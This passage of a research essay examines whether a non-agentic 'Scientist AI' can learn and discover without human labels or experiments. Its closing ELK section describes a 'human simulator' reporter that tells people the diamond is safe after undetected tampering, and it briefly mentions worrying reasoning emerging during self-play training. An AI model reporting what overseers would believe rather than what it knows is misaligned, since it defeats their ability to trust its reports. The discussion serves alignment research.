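When a system has to find its own theory, more computing removes only part of its error. The earlier coin example can show how much. After three heads in a row, the posterior gave a 74% chance of heads on the next toss. Suppose the coin is in fact fair, and a partly trained network forecasts 85%:

| Forecast of heads | Expected log loss on the next toss |
|---|---|
| 0.50, the true probability | 1.00 bits |
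| 0.74, the posterior | 1.19 bits |
| 0.85, the partly trained network | 1.49 bits |

More computing can remove the 0.30 bits between the network and the posterior. Removing the 0.19 bits between the posterior and the truth requires more tosses of the coin or a better prior. The first tail would rule out the two-headed coin. The last 1.00 bits cannot be removed and correspond to the irreducible loss in a scaling law.

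More computing can even make a forecast worse. If the partly trained network output 0.60, its expected loss would be 1.03 bits, and further training would move the forecast towards the posterior and raise the loss to 1.19 bits. So the claim in the 2025 paper that Scientist AI becomes more accurate with more computing holds reliably only when accuracy means closeness to the posterior. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues claim only that more computing brings the forecast closer to the posterior, and they leave measuring the computing error to future work.

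Some computing error may also take too much computing to remove. In an exhaustive search of theories up to a maximum length, each bit added to that length doubles the computing required, so going from 100 bits to 200 takes about $10^{30}$ times as much.

A neural network can do much better by guessing from patterns in the theories it has already tried, but it may still never generate the best one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook a known one. That would help it judge existing ideas but wouldn't make new ones easier to find.

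The two kinds of error also overlap in practice. Kim and colleagues, for example, used extra computing, in the form of ensembles, to get more out of a fixed collection of text. An apparent shortage of data may be partly a shortage of computing, and a researcher can find out only by using more computing.

### What computed data can teach

Simulated data can teach a learner things that people could not read off the rules used to generate the data. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games from a page of rules, and the trained network held megabytes of knowledge that the researchers could not have found by reading that page. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, still applies: no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about the world. In this sense, the games added no information to the rules.

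Finzi and colleagues resolve this by limiting the learner's computing. With unlimited computing, anyone who knew the rules of Go could work out the best move in every position. A real learner can't, so the result of a long calculation can give it new information. They use the term "epiplexity" for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing can extract from data.

To define it, they consider every program $P$ that can predict the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimises

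$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is its expected log loss on the data. The best program's length is the data's epiplexity, and its loss measures what looks random to that learner.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 900,000 bits of loss on some dataset, while a 50,000-bit program leaves 600,000. The longer program has the smaller total of length and loss, so the epiplexity is its length, 50,000 bits. If the longer program exceeds the time limit, only the shorter one counts, and the same data have an epiplexity of 1,000 bits. In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's loss falls during training.

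They tested the idea on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row repeatedly changes according to its own state and its neighbours'. They ran three rules, each of which takes only 8 bits to write down, for 48 steps on rows of 64 random cells, so the three datasets took equally long programs and equal computing to make. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a repetitive pattern, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, which produces apparent noise, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing, and only this dataset had high epiplexity.

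This suggests generating data for their structure. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) rewards a data generator for how much its output raises the epiplexity of a learner's training data. Higher epiplexity predicted better results on other tasks, both with and without further training.

However, Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't measure relevance. A model could learn a lot about rule 54 and still know nothing about medicine. Computed data can help a model work out what its theories imply, which reduces its computing error. But the data can't show which theory is true, or settle a question that the existing evidence leaves open.

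### Problems that a program can mark

Labels may be easier to replace than data, since a program can check some kinds of answer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model set its own programming problems and solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the input 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, an input from the program and output, or the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Its answer is then checked by running the code.

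The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If it solves a problem every time or never, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is one minus its success rate. A problem it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves in six of eight earns 0.25. This steers the model towards problems it finds difficult but can solve.

Two models with 7 billion parameters improved their average scores on mathematics benchmarks by 10.9 and 15.2 points after practising only on coding problems they set themselves. Models trained on expert-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Overall gains from self-set problems rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The method also beat earlier ones that used tens of thousands of human-selected examples, by an average of 1.8 points.

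The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. All the models had already learned from large amounts of human text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to reason from nothing. One of them, based on Llama 3.1 8B, occasionally wrote worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". Reinforcement learning may still create unwanted goals even when it uses no human labels.

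Programs can check answers to much harder problems than these. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of integration, where finding a formula can be difficult but a computer can check a proposed one numerically at a few points. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into a formal language, in which a program can check every proof. Such a checker stays just as reliable when the model becomes better than any person. For this reason, He and colleagues regard outside checks as the most promising way to train without labels. But a checker works only where a program can compute whether an answer is right, and no program can currently compute whether a new drug will help patients.

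### When the model marks its own work

Without a checker, a model's own agreement with itself can serve as the label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had models answer each test question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded answers that matched it. They never used the real answers in training. These were the average scores before and after, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
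|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics were large and carried over to benchmarks the model had not trained on. Performance in science improved only a little, and one model got slightly worse. Zuo and colleagues also found that trained models could beat the original model's majority vote, which might have seemed the upper limit of such training.

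He and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the voting method, later examined why it works. They conclude that it mostly "sharpens" a model by making its existing preferences stronger. If a share $p$ of the model's answers match the vote, a full update raises that share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose $e^{1/\beta} = 2$, so that each update doubles the odds of the winning answer. An answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%. If it is wrong, and the right answer started at 35%, the right answer falls below 0.1% after ten updates.

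They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it was already most likely to give, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Zuo and colleagues' models beat their original vote, which is surprising if sharpening only strengthens existing answers. This may be because practice on one problem changes how a model approaches others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong. Each time, it began to answer two unrelated problems correctly. Training had apparently made the model more consistent, which helped on problems where it already favored the right answer.

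With longer training, the gains disappeared. On a set of about 17,000 problems, voting at first matched or beat training with the real answers. Later the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. He et al. tried five ways of rewarding agreement or confidence and tuned each one, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. One reward led to extremely short answers, because a short text has a higher total probability, and two others led to repetition. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Small training sets avoided this collapse, so the method is more useful for adapting a model to a particular set of questions than for training it indefinitely.

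Several 2026 papers try to make voting more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting discards the information in minority answers, one of which may be correct. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often it changes, and intervenes when the correct answer seems at risk of disappearing.

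These methods can reduce some errors, but *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published in November, finds that others cannot generally be identified or corrected without outside supervision. Sampling more answers doesn't help with those, just as adding judges doesn't correct a misconception that most of them share. (Whether researchers can find out what a model knows in some other way, without labels, is a separate problem.)

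### Training on generated text

Models can also deteriorate when they learn from text that other models wrote, even if nobody rewards them for agreement. This is what researchers usually mean by "model collapse". In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. After several generations, a passage about medieval architecture ended in a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

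Rare things disappear first. If something occurs once in 1,000 documents and a model writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A model trained only on those documents would then have no way to learn about it.

Errors in common things also accumulate. Suppose a statistician estimates average height from 100 people whose heights vary by about 7 cm, so her estimate is typically off by 0.7 cm. She then invents 100 heights around her estimate, recalculates the average from those, and repeats. After 100 rounds, the typical error is 7 cm. If she instead keeps all the earlier data and adds each new batch, the typical error never exceeds 0.9 cm, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total.

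Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for a simple kind of prediction in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and found that keeping the original data also prevented collapse in language models. Shumailov and colleagues had already seen much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text. AlphaFold 2 similarly combined measured structures with its own confident predictions. But the invented heights never bring the statistician's error below the original 0.7 cm, so she would have to measure more people to reduce it further.

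Scientist AI would have some protection from collapse because it would keep judging its theories against a fixed set of real records. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that the system may need its own question-answering network to estimate how well each theory fits the data. If the network handles a true theory badly, it will underestimate the fit, and the system will give that theory too little weight. The system will then generate fewer practice examples from the theory, and the network may never learn to handle it. The researchers present the resulting preference for easily computed theories as mostly useful, but nobody has tested whether it could turn into a form of collapse.

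### What consequence invariance would allow

Consequence invariance permits more of these methods than one might expect, since agreeing with a vote or predicting a program's output does not change the world. But Scientist AI has another requirement, which is that only the Bayesian posterior may achieve the lowest possible training penalty. Several methods that satisfy the first rule break the second:

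| Method | Does it reward effects on the world? | Does it favour honest probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on simulations from the system's own theories | No | Yes, with a suitable penalty |
| Predicting the recorded outputs of programs, with log loss | No | Yes |
| Solving self-set problems, marked right or wrong | No | No |
| Matching a majority vote | No | No |
| Self-play | Only inside the game | Partly: the network predicts the winner, but the player tries to win |

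Marking answers only as right or wrong fails because it encourages certainty. If "yes" is correct 60% of the time, a model that always answers "yes" is rewarded 60% of the time, while one that answers "yes" in 60% of its attempts and "no" in the rest is rewarded only 52% of the time. Voting is worse because it can turn a justified 40% confidence into near certainty without any new evidence.

Self-play is a borderline case. A win inside a simulated game is not an effect of releasing an answer, so the rule as written may allow it, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to avoid a system that behaves like a reinforcement learner trained in a simulation. It would be safer for a separate Go program to play the games and for the Predictor to learn from the records, which count as outputs of executed code. A component rewarded for setting useful problems or generating instructive data would need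 similar care, because its rewards depend on how its output affects another learner.

RLP, a method that He and colleagues describe, seems to fit both rules. The model writes some reasoning before it predicts the next piece of an existing text, and receives a reward based on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. If the probability of the actual next word rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is one bit. The method needs no labels, the text is fixed, and the reward is a difference in log loss, so it favours honest probabilities. Scientist AI's Explainer could learn to generate useful explanations similarly. He and colleagues call the supply of text for such methods effectively unbounded, but estimates by Villalobos and colleagues suggest that it could run short within a few years.

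## Can a system that never runs experiments discover anything new?

More computation cannot show which of two theories is true if both fit all the data equally well. A human scientist would look for an experiment for which the theories predict different results. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that Scientist AI would instead average over the two theories, with no drive to settle the matter by intervening in the world and no way for a user to give it that drive. They note that informative experiments can be harmful, so this restraint is partly a safety feature. But it leaves some questions unanswered and makes others take far longer to answer.

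### What watching cannot settle

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a clinic's patients carry a stomach bacterium ($X = 1$), half have an inflamed stomach ($Y = 1$), and $X$ and $Y$ agree in 90% of patients. The bacterium might cause the inflammation, or it might simply thrive in tissue that is already inflamed. The two theories agree about patients whom a doctor merely observes, but not about people whom the doctor picks at random and infects:

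| Theory | Chance of inflammation in an observed carrier | Chance of inflammation after a deliberate infection |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two, with an even prior | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A million more patient records would leave the 0.7 unchanged, because both theories predict the same records. More computing would not help either, since 0.7 is already the exact posterior answer. Relative to a forecast made knowing which theory is true, this answer loses 0.17 bits per forecast if the bacterium causes the inflammation and 0.13 bits if it doesn't.

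Ten deliberate infections would nearly settle the question. If nine of them led to inflammation, the odds that the bacterium is the cause would rise from even to about 40 to 1, and the predicted probability that the next infection leads to inflammation would rise to 0.89. The real dispute over stomach ulcers involved a similar experiment. In 1984 Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor with a healthy stomach, drank a culture of the suspected bacterium, and his stomach became inflamed.

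The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. The lowest concerns what people observe, such as how common inflammation is among carriers. The middle level concerns what happens when somebody acts, for example by infecting a patient. The highest concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether an infected patient would have stayed healthy without the infection. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It states that for almost every possible system of causes, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system chosen at random has zero probability of being an exception.

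Experiments have limits too. If half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it, the recovery rates alone are not enough to determine whether the drug does nothing or cures half of patients and harms the other half.

The lowest level matters most for a system that only observes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a stronger result for this level, showing that without assumptions, observations never determine the outcome of every possible intervention. The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which it grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite observations.

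Assumptions often fill part of the gap. If carriers usually had the bacterium for years before their stomachs became inflamed, the inflammation can't have caused the infection, though some third factor might still cause both. A predictor that has learned a lot of physics and biology can draw on many such assumptions, so for most causal questions it will favor some answers from the start. But when a system's answers stop improving, its users may not know whether the data lack the answer or the system has failed to think of the right theory. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) proposes studying this with a testbed that keeps one law fixed and changes only how the data are collected, so that the data either can or provably cannot identify the law.

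### The cost in time

Where observations could eventually give the answer, a system that can't choose its own tests may need vastly more of them. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test clearly shows whether a dose is toxic. A researcher who tests 500 milligrams first rules out half the range, and each further test at the midpoint halves what is left. After ten tests, the threshold lies within a range of

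$$\frac{1000}{2^{10}} \approx 1 \text{ milligram}.$$

With random doses, the typical gap between neighbouring doses is 1,000 milligrams divided by the number of tests, so the same precision takes about 1,000 tests. Locating the threshold to one part in a million takes about 20 tests with deliberately chosen doses, or about a million with random ones. Real medical records might be worse than random, because doctors avoid doses they suspect are toxic. If nobody has ever taken more than 300 milligrams, no analysis of the records can locate a threshold at 800.

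Choosing the tests doesn't always help this much. If exactly one of 1,000 compounds works, nothing distinguishes it from the others, and each test covers one compound, then finding it takes about 500 tests on average, whatever order they're run in.

The researcher also doesn't have to consult the system after every test. Testing 31 evenly spaced doses narrows the range to about 31 milligrams, and testing 31 more within that range narrows it to 1 milligram. This takes 62 tests instead of 10, but only two rounds. The extra tests could be worthwhile for a system that depends on people to do the laboratory work.

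### Other people's experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem is less of a problem for a system that reads human writing than for one that only observes the world, because that writing includes reports of many interventions. If a journal has published the results of ten deliberate infections, the Predictor can learn from them without infecting anyone. It would still have to judge how far to trust the report, partly because researchers are less likely to publish trials with null results. If nobody has tested a question, the record may contain no relevant intervention.

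A system can also learn how to experiment from records of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert investigating systems of five linked variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the action that would raise a target variable the most. In the training examples, D never influenced E, even indirectly. They then gave the network new systems in which E depended most strongly on D. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and scored close to the best possible.

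In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered. The network learned to test each of those five once and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had not seen in training. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After a few worked examples with explanations, it could apply an experimental strategy to new cases.

So an AI can learn how to do science from a fixed record. But the network still had to intervene on each new system, because observation alone was not enough. Scientist AI would therefore need someone else to carry out its experiments.

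### Letting people run the experiment

A predictor can help people choose experiments without wanting to know the results. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so scientific discovery does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the stomach example, a scaffold would ask the Predictor how likely inflammation is after a deliberate infection under each theory, and get 0.9 and 0.5. The expected information from one infection is the uncertainty about its result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true theory were known:

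$$H(0.7) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.9) + H(0.5)\right] \approx 0.88 - 0.73 = 0.15 \text{ bits}.$$

Here $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. Observing another patient would yield no information, because the theories make the same predictions about what the doctor would see.

Some experiments are much more informative. In a simulated world from *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided, and both changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. While exploring this world, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. Both should stay red if balls swap colours, or turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, so a single test provided a full bit of information and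 ruled out flipping. A predictor that averaged over the two theories would have given even odds on the result, and a scaffold could have flagged that collision as the one to try.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a language model to assist a Bayesian method for choosing experiments. It scores the resulting theories on how well they predict the outcomes of unseen interventions, with no separate reward for discovery.

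This reply to the problem of passivity seems mostly right, but it has limits. The calculation considers only the theories that the Explainer has generated and the experiments that somebody has listed. If the true cause is a virus that nobody has considered, the most informative test of the bacterium may reveal nothing about the virus. The formula also ignores harm, so the experiment it ranks highest could poison a patient. People would have to restrict what the scaffold may suggest, and they would still need the time and equipment to run the tests.

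### Good predictions without the right law

A predictor with enough data may still not find the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and three did not involve distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true positions, velocities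 and masses, the same search found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues supplied two force readings for each test orbit, which answers a possible objection that the test was unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the orbits alone can't reveal how strong the force on the planet is. The two readings fix the part that depends on mass. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where mass does affect the motion, and got another wrong law.

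A lack of experiments can't explain this failure, because Newton did no experiments on planets either. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

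The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it represented the size and shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly, which is how the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly instead.

The network that had learned ellipses also made better predictions, because using many past positions made it less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy on orbits would therefore favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law. This preference may disappear with more varied data, since ellipses don't help predict the path of a cannonball that hits the ground, while a single force law covers both cannonballs and planets. Scientist AI's prior would also favour one short law over many separate rules, if the system generates that law as a candidate.

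The experiment is weaker as evidence of discovery. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires two. They also found the force inside the network by looking for it, and the network never output a formula.

### Tests of finding laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 324 tasks based on 12 real laws of physics. It alters the laws, for example by changing an exponent, so that a model can't answer from memory. The model chooses the inputs for each experiment, such as two masses and the distance between them, reads the simulated results, and submits a formula. In the hardest tasks, the law is one part of a larger system.

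Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, later tested some smaller models on the same benchmark, with and without a scaffold that records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and the model's current confidence in it. These are the percentages of formulas with the correct structure, though the two groups' set-ups differ somewhat:

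| Model | Simplest tasks | Hardest tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 30 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 7 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with the scaffold | 91 | 18 | 53 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94 | 13 | 67 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B with the scaffold | 94 | 17 | 72 |

Being able to experiment was not enough. Zheng and colleagues found that even a little noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Letting models run code helped the weaker ones but hurt the stronger ones, which tended to stop exploring too early and refine a wrong formula.

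Yu and colleagues classified the mistakes of another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25% of its attempts it made claims that its own data did not support, in 17% it considered too few kinds of explanation, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after noting evidence against it. The scaffold reduced that last figure to 10%. On a chemistry benchmark, removing only the step that updates confidence lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 68%.

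This is encouraging for Scientist AI, even though the models tested were agents. A system close to the Bayesian posterior would lower its confidence in a hypothesis when the evidence went against it, which could prevent some of the premature commitment that Zheng and colleagues observed. However, the scaffold did little to broaden the range of explanations the model considered, which the Explainer would also need to do. On *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), where simulated particles follow non-standard laws, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed only 15% of tasks at the first attempt even with the scaffold.

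Yang and colleagues also removed the assignment, telling 12 models only to explore simulated rooms of balls and boxes. Fourteen of the rooms had one altered law. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did. Its success rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. When it could not build its own apparatus, it succeeded in only 4.8% of attempts.

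The scores of zero may be slightly too strict. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its attempts, but the judge, another OpenAI model, rejected all of its reports for insufficient evidence. Some failures were clear, though. In one room, a red ball began to move by itself, and Gemini 3.7 Flash noticed but continued its planned tests. A predictor might help here even without curiosity, because it would have given that movement a low probability, and a scaffold could flag such events for a person.

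Other benchmarks separate finding a theory from recognising a good one. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), models work from supplied data and often fail to pick the best law among the candidates they have produced. A better-calibrated judge of theories should help. In *EurekaBench* (2026), the strongest agents roughly match or exceed human scientists at prediction but do much worse at deriving scientific insights from the mechanisms they propose.

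*Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes a system that proposes formulas for scaling laws, fits them to results, and keeps improving the best ones. On every task, its formulas extrapolated more accurately than those human researchers had established. These laws are modest, since they summarise a pattern without explaining it, but the result shows that a program can improve on human formulas even in a field its designers know well.

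### Einstein's jump

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a much harder test. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that today's language models could not have invented it. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in many cases, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. In his view, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abduction that scientific invention requires.

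Zahavy argues that induction would have failed to produce general relativity because there was almost no error to correct. Newton's theory predicted nearly everything astronomers could measure. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns from its prediction errors would have had little basis for rebuilding the theory. The best-known confirmation of general relativity, the bending of starlight near the Sun, came after Einstein had published it.

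Zahavy concedes that deduction can do much more. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations for general relativity in 1913 but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravitational fields. Correcting it took two years. Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have derived the theory and found the mistake.

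The assumptions came from imagination. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Conversely, someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see released objects drop to the floor together, as they would on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this idea by simulating physical sensations, which language models lack. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene, so that they can conduct such thought experiments.

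Einstein ran no experiments to reach this idea, which suggests that systems that never run experiments might also discover something new. The main clue was already in the record. In Newton's theory, the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on are separate quantities that happen to be equal, and experiments had shown them to be equal to within about one part in a billion. If a theory allows their ratio to be anything between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely, the chance of such close agreement is about one in a billion.

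That would be overwhelming evidence for a theory that requires them to be equal, except that a defender of Newton could add a short assumption that they are. As Zahavy points out, a system that prefers short theories might choose this patch over Einstein's difficult geometry. But once somebody had written down Einstein's theory, Mercury's orbit would have counted against the patched one, because Einstein's equations accounted for the drift in the orbit without an extra planet. A good Predictor might therefore have recognised general relativity in 1915, but the Explainer would have had to propose it first, which is harder.

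Simulation could help even a system without goals discover something new. A simulator built on Newton's laws would show objects falling the same way in an accelerating lift as on Earth. But it would not show that gravity bends light as much as Einstein's theory predicts, because it could only work out the consequences of the laws it contains.

Results from 2026 count against Zahavy's strongest claim. GPT-6 Astra detected unexpected behaviour in Yang and colleagues' worlds, generated an explanation and tested it, which is abduction on a small scale. AI has also produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Finding a difficult proof usually means guessing which intermediate statements might be both true and useful, and that guess does not follow mechanically from the premises, although Zahavy would class proof as deduction. He also says the simulation he has in mind would take a different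 form in mathematics.

None of these results replaced a physical theory that already fitted almost all the evidence, so his narrower point about general relativity still stands. A direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it proposes that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. But far less text survives from that period than today's models are trained on, so the model might fail only because it had too little training data.

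## Can a model's knowledge be drawn out without human answers?

A model's discovery is useful only if its answers reveal it. Suppose a model trained on the medical literature of 1980 had inferred that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers. If doctors of the time had graded its answers, training would have taught it to answer that stress causes them. Its answers would have stayed at human level even though the model had learned the real cause.

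### The diamond and the camera

Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with the example of an AI system that runs a vault's machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The system's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search program tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

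The footage also looks good if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. In that sense, it has the information that the diamond is gone, although its output shows only a diamond on a pedestal.

The obvious remedy is to ask the model what it knows. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train the reporter on cases they fully understand, including thefts where the tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

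Two very different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, gets its answer from the predictor's model of the world. For instance, if that model records what is at each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location and states it in human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

| | Diamond safe | Clumsy theft | Theft that people can't detect |
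|---|---|---|---|
| Human label for "Is the diamond there?" | Yes | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

If people label only the first two kinds of case, both reporters have the same loss, and it is unclear which one training would find. Also labelling the third kind makes things worse, because training would then favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. A direct translator that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 loses 6.6 bits on each mistaken label, or 133 bits across all 20, while a simulator that predicts the mistakes loses almost nothing on them.

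More cameras and more careful labelling would help, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when a plan is too sophisticated for people to check. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran a contest for ideas in 2022. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that starts from two worlds that produce identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This needs no labels, but a reporter could also earn the reward by answering "no" when the diamond is safe and "yes" when it has been stolen.

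Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a much smaller problem when a measurement eventually settles the question. A forecaster scored against actual events does not improve its score by copying a popular mistake. ELK matters most for questions that no later measurement will answer.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can't easily test a model on questions that nobody can answer, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built a substitute in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model took the place of the human teacher. They trained a much larger model on the small one's answers, mistakes included, and checked whether the student copied the mistakes. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

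$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 75% of the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap on a typical language task. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to be confident, even when it disagreed with the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. Ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer.

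A strong model therefore need not inherit all of its teacher's errors. But Burns and colleagues warned that models may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because pretraining text is full of human errors. The measure also needs correct answers to establish the ceiling, so nobody can compute it for a task beyond human ability.

Later work with human teachers gives some support to this warning. In an experiment described below, people's labels failed to bring out what a model could do, but the labels were so poor that the model could learn little from them.

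### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a teacher. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a base model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. It scores the whole set by

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

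where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

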